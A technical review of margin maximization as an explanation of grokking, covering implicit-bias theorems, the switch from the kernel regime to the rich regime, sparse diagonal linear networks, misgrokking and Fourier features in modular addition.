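# Margin maximization as an explanation of grokking and late feature learning

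## Late generalization, margins and the two regimes of training

Grokking occurs when a neural network fits its training data early but gets new examples right only much later, sometimes after a thousand times as many training steps. Researchers first reported it in small networks trained on arithmetic tables and have since produced it with images, film reviews and molecules. Margin maximization is one proposed explanation. On this account, training first finds a solution that uses the network's random initial features to fit the data but generalizes badly. Training then gradually moves towards weights that separate right answers from wrong ones by the largest margin possible for weights of their size, and the features of those weights generalize to new examples.

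### The first report

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the pattern in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer, the architecture used in today's language models, to fill in tables of binary operations such as addition, division and the composition of permutations. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input did not show that 5 comes after 4. For division modulo 97, where whole numbers wrap round to 0 after 96, the table has 9,312 entries. The network trained on a random half of them and was tested on the other half.

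Training accuracy came close to 100% in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy hardly moved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. The loss on the held-out half of the data rose from roughly step 100 to step 100,000 before it began to fall. Practitioners often stop training once held-out loss stops improving, which here would have ended the run before the network learned to solve the task.

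The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. On the table for composing permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30% of the entries in the training set, removing one more percentage point raised the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%. With plentiful data, the training and test curves moved nearly together. Weight decay, a training term that steadily shrinks the weights, more than halved the data the network needed on the permutation table, compared with most of the other changes that Power and colleagues tried. However, they left it out of the million-step run on division to show how late the network can begin to generalize. A complete explanation must therefore also cover training without weight decay.

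Training can keep changing a model's weights after the training answers are right, partly because many settings of the weights give the same answers. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) gives an example with three weights. The model computes $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+w_3x_3$ and trains on a single case, in which the inputs are 1, 1, 1 and the answer is 3. Any weights that sum to 3 fit this case, including (5, −1, −1), but only (1, 1, 1) adds three numbers in general. Training quickly reaches some point on the plane of weights that fit. The error then no longer pushes the weights along the plane, but weight decay still does, and it moves them to the point of smallest norm, which is close to (1, 1, 1). The model ends up with the right rule because the smallest solution happens to be the right one. If the true rule had been "three times the first number", which also fits the training case, weight decay would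 have moved the weights away from it.

### Margins and the size of the weights

Classifiers have a further reason to keep changing. A classifier scores every possible answer and predicts the one with the highest score. Its margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of a wrong class, which is positive exactly when the prediction is right. The margin on a dataset is the smallest margin over its examples. The usual training objective, the cross-entropy loss, converts the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. With finite scores that probability never reaches 1, so the loss stays above zero even at 100% accuracy, and larger margins always lower it.

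Scaling up a network's weights can increase its margins without changing its predictions. Suppose a two-layer network has ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, and no bias terms, the constants that many networks add in each layer. Doubling all the weights doubles the hidden values, and the output layer doubles them again, so every score becomes four times as large and the prediction for every input stays the same. If the scores for three classes were 3, 1 and 0, with the first class correct, they become 12, 4 and 0. The margin grows from 2 to 8, and the loss falls from about 0.17 to about 0.0003.

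This network is an example of a homogeneous network: multiplying all the weights $\theta$ by a positive number $c$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $c$,

$$f(c\theta;x)=c^L f(\theta;x).$$

For ReLU networks without biases, the degree of homogeneity $L$ is the number of layers. Biases break homogeneity, and so do skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer. Transformers have skip connections, so the exact results for homogeneous networks do not apply to the architecture in which Power and colleagues first saw grokking.

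Since scaling can make the raw margin of any fitting network as large as one likes, the raw margin is useless for comparing two networks that both fit the data. The normalized margin removes the scale. Writing $q_n(\theta)$ for the margin on training example $n$, it is

$$\bar\gamma(\theta)=\frac{\min_n q_n(\theta)}{\|\theta\|^L}.$$

Doubling the weights of the two-layer network multiplies the top and the bottom by four and leaves the ratio alone. What remains depends only on the direction in which the weight vector points. A max-margin solution is a direction with the largest normalized margin on the training data. One can equally search for the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1:

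$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad q_n(\theta)\ge 1\ \text{for all } n.$$

The norm here is the ordinary Euclidean length. Another way of measuring the size of the weights generally picks out another solution.

Margins matter for generalization because they appear in bounds on test error. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, derived such a bound for max-margin ReLU networks. Its main term is proportional to $1/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, where $\gamma$ is the normalized margin and $n$ is the number of training examples, and does not depend on the number of hidden units. A large margin therefore limits the test error, but the bound may be loose, so showing that a small-margin solution generalizes badly requires a separate argument.

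### Two theorems that link training to margins

The first theorem concerns training with weight decay, which the theory treats as a penalty on the size of the weights, usually $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ with a small strength $\lambda$, added to the loss. Wei and colleagues considered a homogeneous network of any depth and width that can classify its training data correctly, trained on the cross-entropy loss plus such a penalty. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the normalized margin of the global minimizer converges to the largest value that the architecture allows. Roughly, this is because the penalty favors weights with a small norm, and the direction with the most margin per unit of norm can reach a low loss with the smallest norm.

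A global minimizer is a set of weights with the lowest possible loss, and gradient descent is not generally guaranteed to find one. Wei and colleagues proved that a noisy version of gradient descent does find one for two-layer networks of infinite width. For networks of ordinary size, the theorem describes the weights that minimize the regularized loss but doesn't show that training reaches them.

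The second theorem describes the course of training and does not require weight decay. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, on losses with an exponential tail, such as cross-entropy. They assumed that the training loss eventually falls low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases. The loss goes to zero, the norm of the weights goes to infinity, and the gap between the smoothed and true normalized margins vanishes. Any direction the weights approach in the long run is the direction of a KKT point of the margin problem above.

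KKT stands for Karush, Kuhn and Tucker. For smooth networks, a KKT point of this problem is a set of weights that satisfies all the constraints and equals a weighted sum of the gradients of the margins,

$$\theta=\sum_n \mu_n\nabla q_n(\theta),\qquad \mu_n\ge 0,$$

where only examples whose margin is exactly 1 may have $\mu_n>0$. The condition plays the part that a zero gradient plays in a problem without constraints. Every optimum has to meet it, but points that are no optimum can meet it too.

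Lyu and Li's proof left open the possibility that the direction of the weights never converges. Ji and Telgarsky (2020) showed in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* that, for the usual kinds of homogeneous network, the direction does converge, and so does the normalized margin on each training example. This is an implicit bias, a tendency of the training method to pick one kind of solution among the many that fit the data, even though the loss has no explicit margin term.

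Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, showed that gradient flow in fully connected linear networks of any depth converges in direction to a global optimum of the margin problem. In fully connected two-layer ReLU networks, however, the KKT point it converges to may not be even a local optimum. They constructed a dataset on which this happens with positive probability from a random initialization. "Gradient descent maximizes the margin" is therefore shorthand. Lyu and Li proved that the normalized margin rises, up to smoothing, towards the margin of a point that satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions. The rise can also be very slow. For logistic regression, the simplest case, *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (2026) cites a tight convergence rate of about $1/\log^2 t$ in the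 training time $t$.

### The kernel regime and the rich regime

Both theorems concern the end of training. The early phase calls for a different tool, which replaces the network by a straight-line approximation around its starting weights $\theta_0$:

$$f(\theta;x)\approx f(\theta_0;x)+\langle\nabla f(\theta_0;x),\ \theta-\theta_0\rangle.$$

The right-hand side is a linear model. The gradient $\nabla f(\theta_0;x)$, with one entry per weight, acts as a fixed list of features of the input $x$, and training only changes their coefficients. The inner product of the gradients for two inputs, called the neural tangent kernel (NTK) after *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), measures how similar the inputs are under these features. As long as the approximation holds and the features barely change, the network is in the kernel regime. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) calls this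 behaviour lazy training. In the rich regime, the features change to suit the task.

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, showed how the initialization scale, the factor $\alpha$ that multiplies the starting weights, controls the transition between the two regimes. Suppose a homogeneous two-layer network starts with an output of zero and with weights ten times their usual size. Because of homogeneity, a given change in the direction of the weights now moves the scores a hundred times as much, so a turn a hundredth as large is enough to fit the training labels. The network fits the data while its weights still point in almost exactly their starting direction, so its features barely change.

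Whether such a solution generalizes depends on the task. Wei and colleagues constructed a task on which it generalizes only with many examples. Each input has $d$ coordinates, and only the first two determine the label. For one label the first coordinate is +1 or −1 and the second is 0; for the other label the roles are reversed. The remaining $d-2$ coordinates are each +1 or −1 at random. Four ReLU units aligned with the two useful axes solve the task, and the global minimizer of the loss with weak weight decay generalizes from a number of examples proportional to $d$. A predictor built on the NTK relies on a very large number of random features and cannot concentrate on the useful ones. Wei and colleagues proved that it needs on the order of $d^2$ examples, whatever its coefficients.

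They also ran a simulation with large starting weights and small weight decay, a combination that later became a standard setup for grokking. They trained a two-layer network on 200 examples from a small reference network, once with a weight decay of 0.0005 and once without. The training error reached zero within 50 steps, and training continued to step 20,000. Without weight decay, few hidden units changed which training examples they responded to, a sign that the network had stayed in the kernel regime. With weight decay, more of them changed, and both the normalized margin and the test accuracy ended higher. Because weight decay altered the norm, the features and the margin together, the comparison does not isolate the margin as the cause of the higher accuracy.

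Training can also leave the kernel regime without weight decay. Ji and Telgarsky used plain gradient descent to train a two-layer network with 10,000 hidden units on simple synthetic points. The decision surface kept changing after the network had classified every point correctly, and it did not end near the max-margin predictor for the initial NTK.

The early solution also maximizes a margin, but over different features from the late one. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) proved in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* that, with exponential loss, large initial weights and small weight decay, the early classifier has the largest possible margin on the NTK features of the starting weights. Lyu and Li showed that the late solution has the largest possible margin on the NTK features of the final weights.

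### The weight-norm account

Before the margin explanation was developed, the leading explanation of grokking was based on the size of the weights alone. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) fixed the norm of the weights at a series of values, searched at each value for the direction with the lowest training loss, and plotted training and test loss against the norm. The training loss was L-shaped, high for small norms and then flat and close to zero. The test loss was U-shaped, with its minimum near some critical norm $w_c$. They called the region around $w_c$ the Goldilocks zone.

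Grokking then has a simple mechanics. A network that starts with a large norm $w_0$ quickly finds a nearby direction that fits the training data. It now sits on the flat part of the L, where the training loss gives it no reason to move. Weight decay shrinks the norm roughly as $e^{-\lambda t}w_0$, so the network reaches the zone after a time

$$t\approx\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{w_0}{w_c}.$$

Experiments by Liu and colleagues supported this. In a toy task, they trained one network to imitate another. When the initial weights were twice the standard size, the time to fit the training data did not depend on the weight decay, but the time to generalize was inversely proportional to it. When the initial weights were half the standard size, the network generalized quickly whatever the weight decay. They then enlarged the initial weights to produce grokking on 1,000 images of handwritten digits,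 and weaker grokking on film reviews and molecules. On a toy addition task, they nearly eliminated grokking by holding the weight norm at a small value.

It is hard to explain why a Goldilocks zone should exist. Lyu and colleagues pointed out that a homogeneous network can represent exactly the same classifiers at every norm, so shrinking the weights of a network that generalizes badly does not change its mistakes. If the norm matters, it must do so by affecting the course of training. Even the zone in its original sense is not tied to a particular norm. *The Goldilocks zone* (2018) introduced the term for a range of norms in which the loss surface curves upwards unusually often. *Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization* (2024) reproduces the effect in homogeneous networks at a fixed norm by varying only the temperature, a number that divides the scores before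 they become probabilities.

Lyu and colleagues' objection applies only to classifiers, for which only the ranking of the scores matters. Liu and colleagues trained their digit network on squared error, which penalizes scores for differing from fixed target values. Under that loss, a network with very small weights does fit worse, which accounts for the left arm of the L. The choice of loss does not explain why, among networks that all fit, those with smaller weights should do better on new images.

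*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) shows that grokking does not require a falling weight norm. A two-layer network trained on modular arithmetic without weight decay grokked while its weight norm rose. Kumar and colleagues argue that large initial weights lead to grokking because they put the network into the kernel regime, and that multiplying the network's output by a large constant has the same effect without changing the weights. The inverse relation between delay and weight decay cannot settle which explanation is right, because the kernel-to-margin theory also predicts it. Lyu and colleagues place the switch at a time of about $\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\alpha$, which is nearly the same formula.

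### The explanation as three claims

Stated so that one can test it, the margin explanation of grokking consists of three claims:

1. The solution that first fits the training data is kernel-like, and it generalizes badly.
2. Training then drifts towards solutions with a larger normalized margin.
3. Solutions with a large normalized margin have features that generalize.

These claims are logically independent, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for all. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, proposes a common diagnostic. If changing the weight decay shifts the time of the transition but not the final accuracy, late regularization is probably at work. A positive result would fit both the drift towards a larger margin and the weight-norm account, and it would not show what the network's features were before the transition. The monograph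 holds that grokking has no single universal cause.

One can test whether the early solution is kernel-like by measuring how far the NTK has moved from its starting value. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) did this in *Why Do You Grok?* for two-layer networks on modular addition, and found that the NTK changed negligibly before the network fitted its training data and drastically afterwards. The early solution generalizes badly because of the nature of the task, and proving this requires showing that no kernel predictor could do well on so little data.

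Lyu and Li's theorem strongly supports the claim that the margin tends to grow during training in homogeneous networks with cross-entropy loss. But their smoothed margin starts to rise as soon as the training loss is low enough, and a rise that lasts throughout the long plateau does not by itself explain a jump in test accuracy at the end of it. Test accuracy could reach 100% while the margin is still far below its maximum. Under squared error, nothing pushes the scores apart once they have reached their targets, so the explanation has to rely on a small norm instead of a large margin.

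The link from large margins to useful features depends most on the details of the task. For modular addition, *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) derives the Fourier features of trained networks, which are periodic patterns in their weights, from the max-margin problem. The link can also depend on the norm that defines the margin. Plain gradient descent favours the Euclidean norm, while Mohamadi and colleagues connect the bias of Adam, the optimizer that Power and colleagues used, with the largest single weight. A solution that maximizes the margin under one of these norms need not maximize it under the other, so a proof that large Euclidean margins produce good features does not automatically apply to a network trained with Adam.

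## Sparse linear classification: a proved switch between two margins

Lyu and colleagues found a test case for the margin explanation in which both the early and the late solution are simple enough to write down. It is a classifier that is linear in its inputs but whose weights are squares of the trained parameters. The early solution has the largest margin for a given Euclidean length of the weights, and training later moves toward the largest margin for a given sum of their absolute values. When only a few inputs matter, the late solution needs far less data. The theorems behind this example cover any smooth homogeneous network and predict when the switch occurs.

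### The assumptions

Lyu and colleagues consider two classes, with labels $y_i=\pm1$. One output $f(\theta;x)$ is then enough, and its sign is the prediction. The margin on example $i$ is $q_i=y_if(\theta;x_i)$. Gradient flow minimizes the exponential loss plus weight decay,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-q_i}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2.$$

The exponential loss behaves like cross-entropy for large margins and is easier to analyze. Training starts from $\alpha\bar\theta$, a fixed vector $\bar\theta$ multiplied by a large initialization scale $\alpha$.

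The theorems need four further conditions:

- The network is homogeneous of degree $L$, and its output is a smooth function of the weights. Smoothness rules out ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero, though Lyu and colleagues expect that the proof could be extended to them.
- The output at the start is zero for every input. Otherwise a large $\alpha$ would blow up the random initial scores. Setting the last layer to zero is one way to achieve this.
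- Some linear classifier on the starting NTK features separates the training data, which is a mild demand when the network has more weights than examples.
- The weight decay $\lambda$ shrinks as a power of $\alpha$, and $\alpha$ goes to infinity.

### Why the switch comes at (log α)/λ

Under gradient flow, the weights change at the rate $-\nabla\mathcal L(\theta)-\lambda\theta$, where $\mathcal L$ is the loss without the penalty. With weight decay alone, they would be $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}\bar\theta$ at time $t$, so they would shrink without turning. Write $s=\alpha e^{-\lambda t}$ for this shrinking scale and express the actual weights as

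$$\theta(t)=s\,(\bar\theta+\delta).$$

The vector $\delta$ measures how far the loss has pulled the weights away from their starting direction. Homogeneity takes the scale out of the network, and a first-order Taylor expansion around $\bar\theta$, where the output is zero, gives

$$f(\theta;x)=s^L f(\bar\theta+\delta;x)\approx s^L\langle\nabla f(\bar\theta;x),\delta\rangle.$$

This is a linear model on the NTK features of the starting weights. It stays accurate as long as $\delta$ is small.

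The size of $\delta$ depends on the scale. To produce a given score, $\delta$ has to be proportional to $1/s^L$. As weight decay shrinks $s$, the direction has to change more and more to keep the same scores on the training data. Once $s$ is of order one, $\delta$ is no longer small and the linear approximation breaks down. Setting $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}=1$ gives the time of the switch:

$$t\approx\frac{\log\alpha}{\lambda}.$$

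For $\alpha=10$ and $\lambda=0.001$, the delay is about 2,300. The scale falls from 10 to 3.7 by time 1,000 and to 1.35 by time 2,000. Halving $\lambda$ doubles the delay to about 4,600, while doubling $\alpha$ adds only about 690. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so with a learning rate of 0.01 the switch would come after about 230,000 steps.

A larger starting scale $\alpha$ also makes the network fit its training data sooner. In the kernel regime, the loss falls at a rate proportional to $\alpha^{2(L-1)}$, at least at first. For a network of degree 2, multiplying $\alpha$ by ten makes the early fit about a hundred times faster and also delays the switch, so the time between them grows.

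Standard proofs about the kernel regime require the weights to stay close to their initial values. Here the weights shrink substantially, losing about 86% of their length by time 2,000 in the example, so Lyu and colleagues had to track length and direction separately.

The figure of 2,300 is only the leading term. With small weight decay, training raises the margins well above 1, and larger scores need a larger $\delta$, so the approximation can fail earlier. Lyu and colleagues proved that the kernel regime lasts at least until

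$$\frac1\lambda\left(\log\alpha-\frac1L\log\log\frac{\alpha^{2(L-1)}}{\lambda}+\text{constant}\right).$$

In the example, with $L=2$, the double logarithm reduces the 2,300 by about 1,200, and the constant is unknown. The correction becomes negligible only when $\alpha$ is enormous. The formula therefore predicts how the delay changes with $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ better than it predicts the delay's exact length.

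### Before and after the switch

Theorem 3.4 of Lyu and colleagues describes the network shortly before the switch, at time $(1-c)(\log\alpha)/\lambda$ for any fixed $c$ between 0 and 1. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, the output for every input $x$, divided by a positive number that is the same for all inputs, converges to

$$\langle\nabla f(\bar\theta;x),h^*\rangle.$$

Here $h^*$ is the unit vector with the largest margin on the NTK features of the training data. The network therefore classifies new inputs the same way as a support vector machine (the classical max-margin method) that uses the NTK as its measure of similarity.

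Theorem 3.5 covers the window of training times from $(\log\alpha)/\lambda$ to $(1+c)(\log\alpha)/\lambda$, for any constant $c>0$. For any sequence of scales $\alpha$ that goes to infinity, one can pick a time in each window such that every limit point of the weight directions at those times is the direction of a KKT point of the network's margin problem. That problem is to find the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

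Since $c$ can be arbitrarily small, the switch takes a vanishing fraction of the time before it. This helps explain why test accuracy can jump after a long plateau, which a steadily rising margin does not explain by itself.

The proof of Theorem 3.5 works with a budget. By the end of the kernel regime, the penalized loss is already tiny, little more than $\lambda$ in size. Gradient flow lowers this loss at a rate equal to the squared length of its gradient, and the loss cannot fall below zero. The gradient therefore cannot stay large throughout the window, and at some moment it nearly vanishes. At that moment the pull of the training examples balances weight decay:

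$$\frac1n\sum_i e^{-q_i}\nabla q_i\approx\lambda\theta.$$

Up to scaling, this is the KKT equation, where each example has a multiplier proportional to $e^{-q_i}$. If an example's margin is clearly above the smallest margin, its multiplier is exponentially smaller and vanishes in the limit, as the KKT conditions require.

### The same switch without weight decay

Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, had already studied the switch without weight decay, in the kind of network to which Lyu and colleagues later applied their theorems. In that setting the scale $s$ does not shrink, so the change of direction $\delta$ can become large only if the scores grow to about $\alpha^L$, which means a training loss of about $e^{-\alpha^L}$. For $\alpha=10$ and $L=2$, ignoring constants, that is $e^{-100}$, or about $4\times10^{-44}$. In the kernel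 regime the loss falls only about as fast as $1/t$, so the switch would take time on the order of $e^{100}$. Weight decay brings the network to the same point in a time proportional to $\log\alpha$.

Moroshko and colleagues also found that training at large $\alpha$ moves gradually between the two solutions, through a family of intermediate ones, provided that the set of examples with the smallest margin stays stable. In their simulations, even on tiny problems with moderate starting weights and realistic training losses, training ended at solutions unlike either extreme. A real run can therefore stop far from both solutions that the limit theorems describe.

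### A linear classifier with squared parameters

The example of Lyu and colleagues is a two-layer diagonal linear network, in which each hidden unit receives only one input:

$$f(u,v;x)=\sum_{k=1}^d(u_k^2-v_k^2)\,x_k.$$

The network can represent only linear classifiers, with effective weights $w_k=u_k^2-v_k^2$. The subtraction allows negative weights and makes the initial output zero when all the parameters start at the same value $\alpha$. The network is smooth and homogeneous of degree 2, so both theorems apply.

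Its NTK is easy to compute. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$ it equals

$$4\sum_k(u_k^2+v_k^2)\,x_kx'_k.$$

At the start, the factor $u_k^2+v_k^2$ is the same for every $k$, so the NTK is a multiple of the ordinary inner product. The early solution is therefore the linear classifier with the largest $L^2$ margin, where the margin is the smallest value of $y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle$ over $i$, divided by the Euclidean length of $w$. In the rich regime the factors become unequal, as training amplifies some input coordinates and suppresses others. Feature learning here means only this reweighting, because the network cannot build new features out of its inputs.

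In the late margin problem, the size of the parameters is their squared Euclidean length, $\sum_k(u_k^2+v_k^2)$. For a given effective weight $w_k$, the term $u_k^2+v_k^2$ is smallest when either $u_k$ or $v_k$ is zero, and it then equals $|w_k|$. Minimizing the Euclidean length of the parameters therefore minimizes the $L^1$ norm of the classifier, $\sum_k|w_k|$, so the global optimum of the late problem is the linear classifier with the largest $L^1$ margin.

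Spreading a fixed total weight over more inputs reduces its $L^2$ norm but not its $L^1$ norm. A weight of 1 on a single input has size 1 under both norms. A weight of 0.01 on each of 100 inputs has size 1 under the $L^1$ norm, but only 0.1 under the $L^2$ norm. Maximizing the $L^2$ margin therefore tends to produce a classifier that combines many weakly predictive inputs, while maximizing the $L^1$ margin tends to produce one that relies on a few strongly predictive inputs.

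### Three useful inputs out of 100,000

To produce grokking, Lyu and colleagues trained the diagonal network on a task where the label depends on only $k=3$ of $d=100{,}000$ coordinates. Each coordinate is +1 or −1 at random, and the label is the majority vote of those three, some possibly with their signs flipped. With $n=256$ training examples and $\lambda=0.001$, the network quickly fitted the training set but did not generalize. Much later, its test accuracy rose sharply to 100%.

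Standard generalization bounds also favor the $L^1$ solution. Lyu and colleagues showed that the classifier with the largest $L^2$ margin generalizes from on the order of $kd$ examples, and the one with the largest $L^1$ margin from on the order of $k^2\log d$. Without constants, these numbers are 300,000 and about 100, and 256 lies between them. However, both are upper bounds on the number of examples needed, so they do not show that the $L^2$ solution fails with fewer. With constants included, the $L^1$ bound guarantees an error below 10% on this task only with roughly 400,000 examples, so it does not explain success with 256.

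A rough calculation shows why the early solution fails. With 256 examples in 100,000 dimensions, the training inputs are almost perpendicular, so the classifier with the largest $L^2$ margin is close to the average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. A useful coordinate agrees with the label three times out of four, so it receives a weight of about 0.5. A useless coordinate still receives a weight of about 1/16, positive or negative, by chance. On a new example, the useful coordinates together contribute 0.5 or 1.5 towards the right answer, but the 99,997 useless ones add noise with a standard deviation of about 20, so the classifier is right about 51 or 52% of the time.

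The same estimate gives the margins of this classifier on the training data. For comparison, the table includes the true rule, which puts equal weight on the three useful inputs.

| Classifier | $L^2$ margin | $L^1$ margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest $L^2$ margin (estimate) | about 20 | about 0.08 | about 51–52% |
| True rule | at least 0.58 | at least 0.33 | 100% |

With 256 examples, the true rule almost certainly has exactly the margins shown. The classifier that has learned almost nothing has a margin more than thirty times that of the true rule under the $L^2$ norm, but under the $L^1$ norm the true rule's margin is four times as large as that classifier's.

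The experiment supports the predicted order of events better than the predicted time. Lyu and colleagues report the starting norm of the whole parameter vector, 128, rather than $\alpha$. If all 200,000 parameters start equal, $\alpha$ is about 0.29, so $\log\alpha$ is negative and the formula $(\log\alpha)/\lambda$ gives no meaningful time for this run. The formula leaves out constants that do not matter in the limit, but one of them, the length of the vector of 200,000 ones that $\alpha$ multiplies, is large here (about 447).

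### Misgrokking

If the late solution generalizes only because its norm suits the task, a different task should reverse the effect. Lyu and colleagues constructed such a task and named the result misgrokking. They drew a random unit vector $w^*$ and random Gaussian points, labelled each point by which side of the plane perpendicular to $w^*$ it fell on, and then pushed the two classes apart along $w^*$, leaving a gap of $\gamma=25$. In every other direction, the points vary by only about 1. They trained the diagonal network on $n=32$ points.

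The network first reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data. After much longer training, test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, the level of guessing.

The early solution works because $w^*$ has a very large $L^2$ margin, with every point at least 12.5 from the plane. But $w^*$ has a large $L^1$ norm because it spreads its weight over all the inputs. With 100,000 inputs, a typical unit vector has an $L^1$ norm of about 250, which reduces the guaranteed $L^1$ margin to 0.05. With so few training points, some inputs match the labels well by chance, and a classifier built on them can easily have a larger $L^1$ margin. Late training then replaces a good classifier with one that relies on these chance matches.

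The same theorems apply to both experiments, and in both the same network drifts towards the solution of its own margin problem. Whether test accuracy rises or falls depends only on the data. A larger margin helps when the norm that defines it suits the task, so for each new task one has to show separately that the late solution generalizes. Misgrokking is also a problem for the weight-norm account, because weight decay here moves the network away from a solution that already generalizes.

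### KKT points and global optima

Theorem 3.5 leads only to a KKT point, whereas the comparison of $L^1$ and $L^2$ margins assumes the global optimum. Vardi and colleagues showed that even a diagonal network can converge to a KKT point that is not a local optimum. Their example has a single training point, $x=(1,2)$ with label +1, and the parameters attached to the second input start at exactly zero. Their gradient is proportional to their own values, so they stay at zero. Training therefore puts all the weight on the first input and ends with an effective $L^1$ norm of 1 for a margin of 1, whereas using the second input would need a norm of only 0.5.

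Vardi and colleagues also proved a positive result. In a two-layer linear network without shared weights, a KKT point reached by gradient flow is a global optimum if none of its hidden units has zero incoming weights. For diagonal networks, this gives the largest $L^1$ margin. Unfortunately, the condition never holds in the network of Lyu and colleagues. At a KKT point, its parameters satisfy

$$u_k=2g_ku_k,\qquad v_k=-2g_kv_k,$$

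where $g_k=\sum_i\mu_iy_ix_{ik}$ and the $\mu_i$ are the multipliers. If $u_k$ and $v_k$ were both nonzero, $2g_k$ would have to equal both 1 and −1. At least half of the hidden units therefore have zero weights at every KKT point, and in a sparse solution nearly all of them do.

The course of training offers a better reply. With the exponential loss and weight decay, the parameters obey

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log u_k=2G_k-\lambda,\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\log v_k=-2G_k-\lambda,$$

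with $G_k=\frac1n\sum_i e^{-q_i}y_ix_{ik}$. All parameters start at $\alpha$, so they remain positive at every finite time, unlike the ones in the counterexample. For a fixed $\lambda$, gradient flow converges, because the penalized loss is an analytic function and weight decay keeps the parameters bounded. If $2G_k$ were larger than $\lambda$ in the limit, $u_k$ would grow forever, which contradicts convergence. The same reasoning for $v_k$ shows that $2|G_k|\le\lambda$ for every input, with equality wherever the effective weight is not zero.

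These are exactly the optimality conditions for minimizing the exponential loss of a linear classifier plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k|w_k|$. That problem is convex, so any point that meets the conditions is a global optimum. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the margin of this optimum approaches the largest $L^1$ margin, by the theorem of Wei and colleagues on weak weight decay. Training the diagonal network for long enough therefore reaches the right solution, but the argument does not show that this happens within the short window of Theorem 3.5.

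Two other theories of weight decay nearly cover this case. *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2025) describes training with weight decay as gradient flow in a geometry that changes over time. In such models, weight decay gradually turns a preference for small $L^2$ norms into one for small $L^1$ norms, and the effect lasts after weight decay is turned off. The paper's convergence theorem requires a loss that attains its minimum, which the exponential loss on separable data never does. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proves that weak weight decay produces a fast phase of fitting followed by a slow drift. The proof assumes that the weights would stay bounded without weight decay, which also excludes separable classification.

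### From a theorem about margins to a proof of grokking

The budget argument for Theorem 3.5 finds one suitable moment in each window. It does not show that the weights stay near a KKT point for the rest of the window, or that the chosen moments all lead to the same KKT point. The result is also strongly asymptotic, because the proof's bound on the relative error in the KKT equation shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{\log(1/\lambda)}$. Halving the bound from its value at $\lambda=0.001$ would require reducing $\lambda$ to $10^{-12}$.

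In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) make the broader objection that a full proof of grokking has to show that the network fits its training data early, keeps generalizing badly for a long time afterwards, and eventually generalizes well. In their view, the theorems of Lyu and colleagues do not establish this, since a KKT point need not be a global optimum. Xu and colleagues give such a proof for ridge regression, a linear model with fixed features, and list the switch from the kernel regime to the rich regime as an open problem.

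They also point to a difficulty in the early phase. Kernel-regime proofs show that each hidden unit stays close to its starting weights, but many small changes can add up to a function that generalizes well.

The objection stands for homogeneous networks in general, but much less is missing for the diagonal network. Theorem 3.4 identifies the early classifier exactly, so showing that it fails means analyzing an ordinary linear classifier, and the estimate above puts its accuracy close to chance. The convexity argument identifies the eventual solution, and the $L^1$ bound guarantees that this solution generalizes once $n$ is large enough compared with $k^2\log d$. The main remaining step is to turn the estimate for the early classifier into a rigorous lower bound on its error.

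The convexity argument requires the network to be linear in its inputs, which ReLU networks are not. Vardi and colleagues showed that gradient flow on ReLU networks can fail to reach even a local optimum when every hidden unit has nonzero weights.

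## Modular addition on the full table: why Fourier features maximize the margin

Modular addition is one of the tasks on which Power and colleagues first saw grokking. Training could only reweight the inputs of the diagonal network, but a network learning modular addition has to build new features, because it receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols. Trained networks represent these symbols with sines and cosines, which they combine to find the sum. For a two-layer network trained on every possible sum, these Fourier features provably have the largest margin.

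### Adding on a circle

The task is to predict $(a+b) \bmod p$ from $a$ and $b$, where $p$ is a prime number. One way to do it is to place the numbers 0 to $p-1$ evenly around a circle, with $a$ at the angle $2\pi a/p$. Adding $b$ means turning by a further $2\pi b/p$, and a full turn takes care of the wrapping round. To read off the answer, one compares the final angle with the angle of each candidate $c$, using the score

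$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

with $k=1$. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other candidate. Any other whole number $k$ from 1 to $p-1$ works too. Since $p$ is prime, $k(a+b-c)$ is a multiple of $p$ only if $a+b-c$ is. The number $k$ is the frequency. Frequencies $k$ and $p-k$ give the same scores, which leaves $(p-1)/2$ different ones.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this method in a small transformer that they had trained on 30% of the pairs modulo 113. The first layer turns each number into sines and cosines at a few frequencies. The middle layers multiply these together, which yields the sine and cosine of the summed angle through identities such as

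$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y.$$

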